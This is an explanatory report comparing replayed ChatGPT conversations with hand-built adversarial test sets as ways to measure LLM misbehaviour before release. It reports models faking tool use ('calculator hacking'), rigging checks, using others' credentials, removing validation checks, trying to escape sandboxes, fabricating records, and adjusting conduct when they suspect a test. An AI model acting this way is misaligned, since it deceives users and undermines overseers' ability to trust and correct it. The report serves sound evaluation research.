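# Replayed deployment conversations versus hand-built adversarial test sets: cost, compute and the reuse of graders

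## Two sources of test prompts

Before developers release a new large language model, they test it for safety, checking whether it will help with a violent crime, encourage a delusion or claim to have finished work it never did. The results help them decide whether to release the model, change it or hold it back. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three stages in a model's life (research, use by the company's own employees and public release), with a safety review before each move to the next stage.

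A test of this kind has three parts: prompts, replies and a grader. A prompt is whatever text the model receives, from a single question to a long conversation that ends with a user's message. The model under test, called the candidate model, writes a reply to each prompt. The grader is a second language model with fixed instructions that checks whether a reply shows one particular misbehaviour. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 misbehaviours in OpenAI's models this way. They wrote separate grader instructions for each misbehaviour, and their graders assessed only the last reply in a conversation.

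If the grader flags 12 replies out of 100,000, the prevalence of that misbehaviour is 12 per 100,000 among replies to those prompts. A developer can keep the same candidate model and grader and get a very different number by taking the prompts from a different source.

### Written tests and replayed conversations

One source is an adversarial test set, a fixed collection of prompts or tasks that a person or program wrote, generated or selected because they are likely to provoke a failure. For example, a tester who wants to know whether a model will cheat when it cannot succeed might write a few hundred variants of a programming task with checks that no honest program could pass. She gives them to the candidate model and has the grader look for replies that rig the checks instead of admitting failure. Williams and colleagues include some impossible coding tasks of this sort among the conventional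 tests in their study.

The other source is the record of what users have already typed. Suppose a user asked last month's model to compare two phone contracts, and then asked what the more expensive one would cost over three years. The developer keeps the conversation up to and including that last question, which is called the prefix, and removes the old model's answer to it and everything after. The candidate model writes its own answer to the prefix, and a grader reads it. Replay repeats this process over a large, representative sample of conversations. OpenAI calls its version "deployment simulation".

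The contracts example looks harmless, but its last question involves arithmetic, which leaves room for a misbehaviour that appeared with GPT-5.1, a model OpenAI released in late 2025. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". A tester would have had to imagine this behaviour to write a prompt for it. With replay, developers can also audit the replies, running an open-ended search for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have turned up calculator hacking before release. They treat this as limited evidence of how sensitive such audits are, because it is one case and the behaviour was fairly common.

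Replay differs from simply borrowing real prompts because it uses a representative sample. Williams and colleagues drew user messages uniformly at random from eligible recent ChatGPT traffic, so each kind of request appears in the sample about as often as it does in that traffic. They excluded some traffic, such as business accounts and conversations with file attachments. Their figures describe the remaining conversations, about 1.3 million from four successive models between August 2025 and March 2026.

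### Behaviour under pressure and behaviour in ordinary use

A pre-release test can show how a model behaves under adversarial pressure or in rare, dangerous situations, or it can estimate how often the model will misbehave in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the post that accompanied the study, describes these as intertwined goals of existing tests. It recommends replay only for estimating how often misbehaviour will occur and for finding new misbehaviours.

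An adversarial test set is well suited to testing a model under pressure but poorly suited to estimating how often it will fail in deployment. If a tester collects 200 prompts because they look dangerous, and the model fails on 10 of them, the 5% failure rate applies only to those 200 prompts. To forecast the rate in deployment, she would need to know how often users send prompts like hers and how often the model fails on all the prompts she did not think to include. OpenAI similarly warns that results from its own misalignment tests, which use deliberately difficult environments, should not be read as "directly representative of real-world misbehavior".

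How often a model fails matters because so many people use it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that when people query models billions of times a day, even rare worst-case behaviour will occur. Two models might both fail under a clever attack, yet one might cause ten times as much harm as the other in daily use.

Replay has the opposite weakness, in that it can miss rare failures. OpenAI says that in its experiments the method could not be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. On a service with a billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen 5,000 times daily. For some failures a single occurrence is too many, and a developer who wants to know about those has to search for them rather than wait for them to appear in a sample.

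### Real prompts picked for difficulty

Most of the tests that developers run fall somewhere between invented prompts and a fair sample of traffic. The most important hybrid for the comparison with replay is Challenging Prompts, an OpenAI test set of real user prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI publishes the results in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany each release. It was still doing so in the autumn of 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both have a section on the results.

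A test can use real prompts and still be unrepresentative of real traffic. Challenging Prompts have authentic wording, so a model is less likely to recognize them as a test, but they are far from a typical sample. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content on 6.7% of the Challenging Prompts for that category. In real traffic after release, the rate was about 110 per 100,000 replies, roughly sixty times lower.

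The gap is not always sixtyfold, so a developer cannot forecast the rate in live traffic by dividing the test-set rate by sixty. On the Challenging Prompts for extremism, GPT-5 and its next three successors all scored zero, while their rates in live traffic were 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000. These rates are small, and the exact ratios deserve little trust. Still, a test set that records the failures of past models cannot help with forecasts for a category where none of its prompts makes the new model fail. Williams and colleagues nonetheless chose Challenging Prompts as the main conventional method to compare with replay, reasoning that real prompts should predict real behaviour at least as well as invented ones. That makes the comparison fairly demanding but partial, because the set covers only 9 of their 20 categories and none of those that concern deception or cheating.

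Other test sets also combine the two sources. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported that recent models did almost perfectly on its standard set of disallowed requests, so the set no longer distinguished better models from worse ones. It introduced a harder set, "Production Benchmarks", whose conversations it described as representative of production data. Outside researchers have similarly drawn test prompts from WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI notes that several benchmarks consist of small sets of difficult prompts selected from WildChat, whereas it uses the conversations without such selection.

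Developers can also run both kinds of test. *GPT 5.5*, a review of that model's system card by the commentator thezvi, describes a set of deliberately hard cases followed by a check against a "production-like distribution" of user traffic.

A developer can still estimate how often failures occur from a selected sample of prompts if it knows how strongly the selection favoured some prompts over others. If risky conversations make up ten times their natural share of the sample, each failure among them can count for a tenth. Williams and colleagues suggest this method for rare failures as future work. OpenAI has since described a tool named LASER, which combines simple statistical classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth evaluating. Challenging Prompts have no such correction factor. To forecast failure rates from them, Williams and colleagues had to fit a curve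 for each category, relating the scores of three earlier models to the rates those models later showed in use, and three points is little data for fitting a curve.

### OpenAI's claim about effort

Replay at OpenAI goes back at least to December 2025, when Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll wrote about "production evaluations" on the company's alignment research blog. They named two aims in the post's title, to avoid evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) and to anticipate misalignment. Williams and colleagues cite that post as the source of their misalignment categories, which they refined slightly. They also cite a related 2013 paper on online advertising by Léon Bottou and colleagues, which addressed how to work out from past records what a changed system would have done.

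On June 16, 2026, OpenAI published the full study and an accompanying post, which has a table comparing replay with what OpenAI calls traditional evaluations. The version below is a paraphrase.

| Area | Traditional evaluations | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Better for rare but severe risks | Better for the range of risks likely to appear in real traffic |
| Representativeness | Aimed at particular past or predicted risks, including very rare ones | Reflects risks above a certain prevalence in current traffic |
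| Evaluation awareness | Possibly obvious signs of a test, unless the prompts come from deployment data | Realistic context seems to reduce it significantly |
| Effort | Custom prompts and setups take significantly more manual work | A one-time infrastructure cost, then reuse of prefixes and of graders for known misbehaviours |

The first three rows concern the quality of the evidence, and OpenAI has published measurements for them. For example, when the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction of the change more often than Challenging Prompts did. The last row concerns money and labour. OpenAI argues elsewhere in the post that a developer can improve replay's coverage by simulating more traffic, so the quality of this part of risk assessment grows with compute, where previously it grew with the manual effort of building more tests.

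The words "this part" are an important restriction. OpenAI calls replay a complement to adversarial testing, and *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, still places it beside fixed tests and adversarial searches. A developer who adopts replay on OpenAI's advice will therefore pay for both replay and adversarial testing. The heading "traditional evaluations" is also broad, covering both elaborate artificial environments, which cost a lot to build, and sets like Challenging Prompts, whose prompts users have already written. How much manual work replay saves must depend a good deal on which of these it is compared with.

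The effort row and the argument about compute contain three claims that an outsider could check, given the right data.

The claim about cost is that replay takes less human work than custom test sets once the infrastructure exists. Checking it would take records of the staff time spent building and maintaining both, and OpenAI's post contains no such figures. The description of the infrastructure work as "one-time" also needs scrutiny. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, then made the pipeline more realistic and registered new ones on April 20. Even after that, they traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay setting and the live product. Some of this work was surely needed because it was a first attempt. But engineers will have more to imitate whenever the product gains new tools, which looks more like ongoing work.

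The scaling claim is that more compute yields better risk assessment. Williams and colleagues put it more carefully than the post does, saying that replay largely turns coverage into the two problems of running enough conversations and having an audit sensitive enough to detect what went wrong in them. More compute clearly solves the first problem, since a larger sample reduces sampling error and reveals rarer failures. It doesn't correct for a browser tool that behaves differently in the test than in the product, or for users who change their habits when a new model arrives. Measuring how far forecast errors fall as the sample grows, and where they stop falling, would test the claim.

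The claim about reuse covers both prefixes and graders. One conversation prefix can serve any number of candidate models, but prefixes go stale. Williams and colleagues found signs that the most recent traffic gives the best forecasts, though other changes to the product over the same months make the evidence less clear. A developer who follows that advice reuses the machinery for collecting prefixes more than the prefixes themselves. The study used graders that OpenAI had already validated for the conventional tests in its system cards. A fresh adversarial test set for a known misbehaviour could use the same graders. For a misbehaviour that an audit has only just discovered, no grader exists yet, whichever kind of prompt revealed it, and someone has to write and check one before anyone can measure a rate.

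## Writing and maintaining an adversarial test set

An adversarial test set often starts from a failure that someone has already seen. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), for example, reports that the company's coding agents were more likely to attempt actions that destroy data when they came across a user's edits in the middle of a task. OpenAI trained its next agent to leave such edits alone, then built a test to check whether the training had worked.

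### From a named failure to a frozen set

The developer first has to define the failure narrowly enough for a grader to recognize it. In the tests for its GPT-6.2 models, for example, OpenAI narrows the broad category of "misleading users" to concealing or misrepresenting an obstacle that prevents the model from completing a task. A grader can check for this against the record of what happened.

Developers can produce many adversarial prompts with little effort by recombining old ones. For its version of StrongReject, an academic test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into requests from its existing tests of disallowed content and ran the replies through the same graders. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach to testing whether models would sabotage AI safety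 research. The team, who work with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built each scenario by choosing a setting for each of four factors: the purpose of the research, the method, whether the work might lead to the tested model's replacement, and whether the model worked alone or with a user.

Prompts that need specialist knowledge take far more labour. For TroubleshootingBench, a test of biological laboratory skills, OpenAI asked scientists with relevant PhDs to write out procedures they had used. The scientists wrote three questions per procedure, each about an experiment spoiled by a realistic mistake, and independent experts reviewed the material. The set has 52 procedures and 156 questions, and 12 more experts with PhDs took the test to provide a human baseline. For a second set, OpenAI turned 108 existing multiple-choice questions from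 ProtocolQA, a dataset by the research organization FutureHouse, into open questions, but it still recruited 19 PhD scientists for the baseline.

Both sets measure what a model can do rather than how it tends to behave, so they are only a rough guide to the labour needed to build a test of misbehaviour. OpenAI lists the people involved in the baselines but does not report their hours or pay, so readers cannot work out a price per question from its account.

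If a test set contains only harmful requests, a model can score perfectly by refusing everything. Developers can guard against this by also testing the model on harmless requests. The AI company Reflection reports both results for its model Beam, which refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

For agents, which run commands and call other software, the author must also build an environment for them to act in. An impossible coding task needs a code repository, a plausible bug report and a way for the agent to submit its work and falsely claim success. The author can easily leave out details of a real setting. OpenAI acknowledges that Cyber Range, its emulated computer network for models to attack, has no defenders who might interrupt an attack and little of the clutter that builds up in a network people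 use. Both omissions make attacks easier.

The author then writes the grader's instructions and compares its verdicts with human judgement. In an older example, OpenAI used a grader based on o1-preview, a 2024 model, for its long-form questions on biological threats. OpenAI designed the questions and scoring guide with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with expertise in dangerous biological agents. It then compared the grader's marks with those of a trusted biosecurity expert and used the expert's feedback to adjust the guide and the grader.

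This check is harder for rare failures. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed case of sabotage, so they had no real examples for tuning their grader. People reviewed a subset of the transcripts it flagged and found that every flag in that subset was false.

Finally, the developer freezes the prompts, environment and grader, so that a difference in score reflects a difference between models.

### Repairs and replacements

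A frozen set becomes less useful as models improve. The coding model codex-1 refused 98% of the malware requests in a set that OpenAI's policy experts had developed, and two later models refused 100%. The set can still show that a model has become worse, but not which of two good models is better. Refusals can also prevent a test from measuring a model's knowledge, as happened when OpenAI ran long-form questions on biological threats and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max refused them all.

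Developers respond by writing harder sets or by changing the kind of test. The list below shows how often OpenAI did this in about a year. It draws on the same system card and on OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Introduced Cyber Range |
| July 2025 | Rebuilt its set of hacking challenges, adding recent ones and removing trivial ones |
| August 2025 | Expanded Cyber Range from two scenarios to five |
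| By November 2025 | Added Production Benchmarks because the Standard set was relatively saturated |
| By March 2026 | Added long conversations with simulated users about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, where older tests had also saturated |
| By March 2026 | Replaced the StrongReject test with harder jailbreak attempts that adapt over several turns |
| April 2026 | Announced that it would drop two tests of whether a monitor can detect misconduct from a model's reasoning, until it had fixed them |

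Replay is less exposed to saturation, because a rate close to zero is still an estimate of how often users will meet the failure.

The two tests that OpenAI dropped had faulty grading. In one, Anti-Scheming, the monitor looked for anything suspicious in the model's reasoning while the grader looked for one specific failure, so the two could disagree even when both worked correctly. GPT-5.4 scored worse than GPT-5 on this test, and OpenAI concluded only after reading samples by hand that much of the drop probably came from this mismatch.

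A test can also become less useful when developers train a model on similar material. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 on prompt injections, attacks that hide instructions in text the model reads, with test cases taken from the same data it had used for training. It warns that the scores therefore do not show how the model would handle new attacks. Anthropic had a related problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training material closely resembled one set of synthetic tests. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the rate at which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% on that set over the later stages of training.

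### How easily models recognize a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it, which would make its score a poor guide to ordinary use. To measure this problem in GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues gave a separate copy of the model the full record of a conversation or task and asked whether it came from real traffic or an evaluation. They also used monitors to read the reasoning GPT-5.2 produced while it worked, looking for metagaming and for explicit statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend).

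| Measure on GPT-5.2 | Traditional tests | Real traffic | Replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the record an evaluation | 98.9–100% | 5.38% | Within 2.6x of real traffic |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.20–26.80%, alignment tests only | 0.018% | Within 2.6x of real traffic |
| Reasoning shows metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% | Within 2.6x of real traffic |

The alignment tests had the highest metagaming rates, at 62% to 76%. Replay came much closer to real traffic on all three measures, which supports OpenAI's claim that realistic context reduces evaluation awareness.

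However, the detector's near-perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. Four of the six sources of traditional tests measured capability, including SWE-Bench, which uses software problems, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose problems are easy to tell apart from typical chat messages. Challenging Prompts were not among the six, so the comparison gives no direct evidence about adversarial sets made from real users' messages. The detector was also asked directly whether it was looking at a test, a question that a model working on a task may never consider.

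Metagaming is a broader category than evaluation awareness. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, writing on OpenAI's alignment research blog in March 2026, define it as reasoning about feedback or oversight that comes from outside the scenario's story. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in a test. In one of their examples, a prompt tells the model not to use code for intermediate calculations. The model considers using code secretly, but obeys because it reasons that someone inspecting the conversation would see the code. The same reasoning could lead it to disobey when it thinks nobody is watching.

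This habit can develop without any training on alignment tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that during the part of o3's training aimed at improving its capabilities, the share of alignment-test samples in which the model said it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. According to a later Forkast report, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol shows more metagaming than in GPT-5.5. Test authors therefore have to keep making their tests more realistic just to keep them equally convincing to newer models. OpenAI warned in December 2026 that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

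A fall in these rates is hard to interpret. On a test that pressures the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% late in o3's capability training to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or was still metagaming but had stopped writing about it in its reasoning. Any measure that depends on a model's written reasoning has this weakness, including two of the three in the table above.

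### Recognition can bias a result either way

The usual worry is that models behave better when they know they are being tested. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, described experiments that support this in a talk summarized in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025). Removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour, and injecting awareness reduced it. This problem can make a test almost useless. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* points out that Apollo cited evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6.

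OpenAI later found a bias in the opposite direction. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test called "respecting warnings" and in similar situations from de-identified logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

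Hsu and Arnesen's explanation is that the models often misidentified the purpose of the test. Runs succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model correctly inferred that it should respect warnings, and 22.8% of the time when it inferred that the test was about resisting prompt injections. The mistake is understandable, since a warning that appears mid-task can look much like an instruction planted by an attacker, which a model should ignore in an injection test.

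This is only a correlation, and confusing scenarios might cause both wrong guesses and failures. The test cases also matched the real ones only approximately. Still, given the study, it is hard to assume that a test score overestimates how well a model behaves in use. A developer could not correct the score by subtracting a fixed amount, because the size and direction of the bias depend on what the model believes the test rewards. The score remained useful for comparing models, since OpenAI found that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use.

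Real context evidently does not guarantee that a model will take its situation to be real, which also limits the argument for replay. In the real Codex cases, models mentioned a test far more often than GPT-5.2 did in ChatGPT, though the products, models and methods of selecting cases differed.

AISI encountered both biases after a security incident in July 2026 involving Anthropic's model Mythos 5. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) explains that a model may misbehave more if it thinks the computer services it uses are simulated, because nothing seems to be at stake, and may misbehave less if it recognizes an alignment test. For most of the models, the reasoning in a majority of samples considered whether internet services were simulated, and it often treated the same services as real elsewhere in the same transcript. Because the reasoning is this inconsistent, an evaluator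 cannot simply discard the runs in which the model suspected a simulation or a test and trust the rest.

### Generating scenarios with a model

Researchers who write their own test prompts may give the test away by their style, so changing who writes the prompts can make the test less recognizable. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that text in the style of AI researchers made models 13% to 27% more likely to indicate that they were in an evaluation than ordinary text did. Even when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) described a deployment, models indicated an evaluation 15% to 55% of the time.

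Another approach is to have a language model play the people and systems that the tested model deals with. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri works this way. A person describes a scenario, and an evaluator model uses the description to write the system prompt, define the available tools, send the user's messages and invent the results of tool calls. If the tested model refuses to take part or says it is being tested, the evaluator can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else.

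Petri saves a great deal of writing, but Souly and colleagues found that the tests it produced were often unrealistic. The evaluator sometimes gave the tested model suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results. They therefore intercepted the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends to Anthropic's servers to learn its tools and pattern of requests, then built a closer imitation of it on top of Petri.

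To test how well the new setup imitated real use, researchers ran tasks from AISI's own use of Claude Code through it. They showed models a real transcript and a simulated one and asked which was more likely to be a test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged transcripts from the original Petri more test-like than those from the new setup in 74% of comparisons.

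The sabotage scenarios were less successful, and still looked more test-like than real use to every model that Souly and colleagues tested. Across the test scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before replying, compared with 17.1% for the Opus 4.5 version. Souly and colleagues distinguish clues in the environment, which better engineering can remove, from clues in the task. For example, a request that a model help retrain its own replacement is suspicious however convincing the file system looks. Some test awareness may be unavoidable for dangerous situations that rarely arise in real work.

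People still wrote the options for each scenario, reverse-engineered Claude Code, tuned the prompts used to ask models to spot a test, and read flagged transcripts. The evaluator model did the repetitive work of acting out each scenario.

### Searching with auditor agents

OpenAI takes automation further with auditor agents, which it described in December 2026. It gives them a large amount of compute to look for ways a model might misbehave. An auditor can alter a task or its environment, watch what the model does, and adapt its next attempt. Auditors have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing validation checks that were in the way, trying to escape an isolated environment to recover lost data, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user.

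OpenAI's December account describes three kinds of measurement: auditing agents, a fixed test set, and observation of models during training and real use. OpenAI uses the fixed test set to compare models and detect the return of known failures. Observation covers a wider range of tasks, and OpenAI includes replay in this category as a way to compare models on the same real conversations. However, observation misses whatever the monitors fail to detect, and when safeguards block a bad action, OpenAI can't see what the model would have done next. Auditing agents can look for failures that are too rare to appear in routine traffic or too harmful to wait for.

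An auditor's findings can become part of a fixed test set. When a finding exposes a gap in its tests, OpenAI validates the failure and builds a new test from it, which it then uses to compare models and check possible fixes. The auditor thus takes over much of the test author's work of imagining how a model might fail. Someone still has to decide whether the behaviour is really a failure, and the new set will have the same problems of saturation and recognition as the old ones.

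This complicates OpenAI's contrast between traditional tests, which take manual effort, and replay, which takes compute. TroubleshootingBench took a lot of skilled labour to build, but auditor agents, which are also adversarial, run mainly on compute. Replay runs on compute too, but engineers have to keep the simulated product faithful to the live one. A developer who wants to spend less on labour can automate either approach, so the choice should depend on what the developer needs to know.

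Automated search cannot estimate how often failures occur in deployment, which is the main advantage of replay. If an automated auditor finds a situation in which an agent borrows someone else's password in 30 out of 100 runs, the 30% applies only to that situation, just as a failure rate on hand-picked prompts applies only to those prompts. The auditor also looks for situations that make the rate as high as possible. With twice the compute, it would probably find more failures even though the model was no more dangerous. OpenAI acknowledges this limitation. According to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, audit results depend on the auditors' access and resources and do not show how often a problem occurs in real work.

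Petri has the same limitation, and its rollbacks make even the rate within a test ambiguous. If a model refuses on the first branch of a conversation and cooperates on the second, an evaluator could count either outcome. Souly and colleagues report separate results for the last branch, any branch and the average across branches. They also noticed that an evaluator strongly instructed to find misalignment would sometimes make an ordinary task more provocative. For example, it turned a project to improve a model's mathematics into one about teaching models to do students' homework, which some models refused to help with. This is useful when searching for misalignment, but it would invalidate a measurement of how models respond to ordinary research requests.

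OpenAI converts one test-set score into an estimate for ordinary use. Its fairness test uses more than 600 prompts to check whether a model's replies differ in harmful ways depending on whether the user's name suggests a man or a woman. OpenAI chose prompts that were about ten times as difficult as typical traffic, so it divides the result by ten. But it selected them because an older model, GPT-4o-mini, often gave biased replies to them. A newer model may be biased on different prompts, in which case dividing by ten would give the wrong rate.

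## Building a pipeline that replays real conversations

Replay takes its prompts from ordinary traffic without favouring difficult ones, so it does not need a correction factor like the one in OpenAI's fairness test. Williams and colleagues divide the work into five steps. The developer samples conversation prefixes, generates new replies, audits them for unfamiliar misbehaviour, estimates how often each known misbehaviour will occur, and repeats the measurement after release.

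An invented conversation can illustrate each step. In October 2025, a woman asks ChatGPT, then running GPT-5, to compare two phone contracts that cost $38 and $45 a month. She goes on to ask what the more expensive one would cost over three years, whether she could cancel it early, and how to keep her old number. OpenAI is preparing to release GPT-5.1 and wants to know how it will behave. (In reality, OpenAI applied the method to GPT-5.1 only in retrospect.)

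### Sampling recent conversations

The sampler picks individual user messages at random. The woman sent four, so her conversation has four chances to enter the sample, while a conversation with a single question has one. This is the right weighting for estimating prevalence, because prevalence is a share of replies and ChatGPT replied to each of her messages. Suppose the sampler picks her second message, so the prefix ends with the question about three years.

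Her conversation is eligible only if she allows OpenAI to use her data to improve its models. Before using any conversation, OpenAI automatically removes account-linked identifiers and other identifying information, so a customer number she pasted into her question should not reach the candidate model.

The study also left out Temporary Chats (which ChatGPT keeps out of a user's history), conversations by OpenAI's own employees, and traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex and the API, the interface through which other companies build on OpenAI's models. Some of these are separate products, and a developer who wants a forecast for one of them should sample conversations from that product. Williams and colleagues excluded conversations with file attachments because their pipeline could not yet process the files. If the woman had uploaded the two contracts as files, they would have excluded her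 conversation.

Each exclusion narrows what the forecast covers. People may well use Temporary Chats for private matters, and replies that encourage a delusion, for example, could be more or less common there. Checking the forecast after release would not reveal any such difference, because the check excludes the same kinds of conversations.

The developer must also decide how far back to sample conversations. A long window covers more kinds of conversation and evens out seasonal changes, such as the start of the school year, while a short, recent one should look more like the traffic the new model will receive. Williams and colleagues chose long windows. Their GPT-5 sample spanned about fourteen weeks, and their GPT-5.2 sample ended on January 31, 2026, nearly five weeks before they registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4.

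They later found reasons to prefer recent data. They compared how much each misbehaviour's rate varied from week to week under one model with how much it changed from one model to the next. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between adjacent deployments. A new model made more difference than the passage of time only among the largest changes, those above the 75th percentile.

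If a typical rate drifts this much while the model stays the same, prefixes from three months ago may not represent next month's traffic well. However, OpenAI also changed the system prompt and other settings during these deployments. Such changes can alter a model's behaviour even if users send the same messages, and newer prefixes would not correct for that. Chance may also account for some of the variation. If 200,000 GPT-5 conversations are spread evenly over fourteen weeks, each week has about 14,000, and a misbehaviour that occurs in 5 of every 100,000 conversations would turn up less than once a week on average.

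A service with heavy traffic can collect a sample that is both large and recent. OpenAI drew about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations from two weeks in March 2026, more than three times as many as it took from fourteen weeks of GPT-5 traffic. A company with less traffic would have to include older conversations to reach that sample size, and weigh the benefit of more data against its age.

### Regenerating a single reply

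In the second step, GPT-5.1 receives the prefix in a setting that resembles the live product as closely as possible, including a browser tool. For agents that edit files or contact other services, a developer has to simulate those tools as well. GPT-5.1 enters 36 × 45 into the browser, gets 1,620, and ends the simulated conversation by telling the woman that it has looked up the cost.

GPT-5.1 is continuing a conversation that GPT-5 began. If GPT-5.1 had written the original comparison, it might have included the three-year totals, and the woman would have asked something else. Williams and colleagues therefore call their method a single-turn approximation, which may not capture how users and a new model adapt to each other. The sample still includes long conversations, but the old model wrote every reply in them except the last.

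The pipeline cannot reuse the woman's third message, because she wrote it in response to GPT-5's answer. If GPT-5.1 has already explained the cancellation terms, she has no reason to ask whether she can cancel early. The pipeline therefore needs new messages from her side, which another language model usually writes. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates, though OpenAI says that doing so may become important for making simulations more faithful.

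Another reason to stop after one reply is that simulated users can make an AI agent look better than people do. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, studied τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer service for an airline and a shop. They recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks, and had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models made the agent look better than it did with people.

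The simulated customers were too cooperative. They volunteered details that people left out and were less likely to push back when something went wrong. Only 1.0% of the messages from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, were short, compared with 29.0% of those from people. GPT-4o was also polite in 49.0% of its messages, while people were polite in 15.3% of theirs. Hindustan Times' *When AI plays the customer* describes one task that involved returning an air purifier. The person typed just a name and ZIP code, was not sure which order it was, and took eight turns. GPT-4o answered in full sentences and finished in three.

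More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers, and better instructions may not be enough either. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their own findings and tried it on 50 tasks. The prompt made some of the simulator's behavior more like people's, but its overall score for resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The comparison is limited because the human participants were also acting and had no real product to return.

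*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's shopping tasks. Simulation overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Using a different model to simulate the user could change the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

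*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used chats with real customers and a design much closer to replay. In the 2,790 chats, a matchmaking company in China used a language model to sell its services, and 793 led to a sale. One model read a real conversation up to a certain point and wrote only the customer's next message. A second model then classified both the simulated message and the real one.

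The simulation was close to reality for customers who eventually paid. Among those who did not, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones, while 21.9% of real messages and 40.1% of simulated ones weighed up the purchase. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest made it more resistant in general, even when it was playing someone who went on to pay. This is a single-author preprint about one company, but it is relevant to replay because the error appears in the first simulated message, and every later turn would build on it.

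None of these studies measured how often a model misbehaves, so they do not show that simulated users would distort a forecast of misbehavior such as harassment. But simulated users plausibly could. A model that encourages emotional dependence has more opportunity to do so if the user never leaves, and a model that becomes abusive when insulted may seem harmless if the user is always polite.

Replay stops after the new model's first reply, so every user message is genuine, but it cannot show failures that take the new model several turns to develop. Finding those failures requires other tests, such as OpenAI's long simulated conversations about mental health. The developer then has to accept the weaknesses of simulated users or pay people to take part.

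### Auditing for unfamiliar misbehaviour

In the third step, an automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misalignment not on the developer's list. GPT-5.1's figure for the phone contract is correct, so the woman would have had no reason to complain. But an auditor with access to the tool calls could detect that GPT-5.1 claimed to have looked something up when it had only done a calculation.

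Someone then has to decide whether the finding is new. A reviewer could reasonably file the reply under "lying about tools", an OpenAI category that covers misstated tool outputs and invented results, but OpenAI tracks calculator hacking separately. To limit this discretion, Williams and colleagues registered rules in advance for their audit of GPT-5.4, including independent adjudication of whether a behaviour fell outside the existing categories. They would then write a grader for each new behaviour and count how often it occurred.

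A prefix only has to give the candidate model an opportunity for calculator hacking, such as a question that involves arithmetic, so the GPT-5 conversations that supplied the prefixes did not need to contain the behavior themselves. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that much older prefixes also work. When GPT-5.1 replied to WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, it engaged in calculator hacking about as often as it had after its release.

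However, old prefixes cannot include situations that did not exist when users wrote them. If GPT-5.1 had come with an entirely new tool for making purchases, no earlier user would have asked ChatGPT to use it, and an audit of replayed conversations could easily have missed ways the model might misuse the tool.

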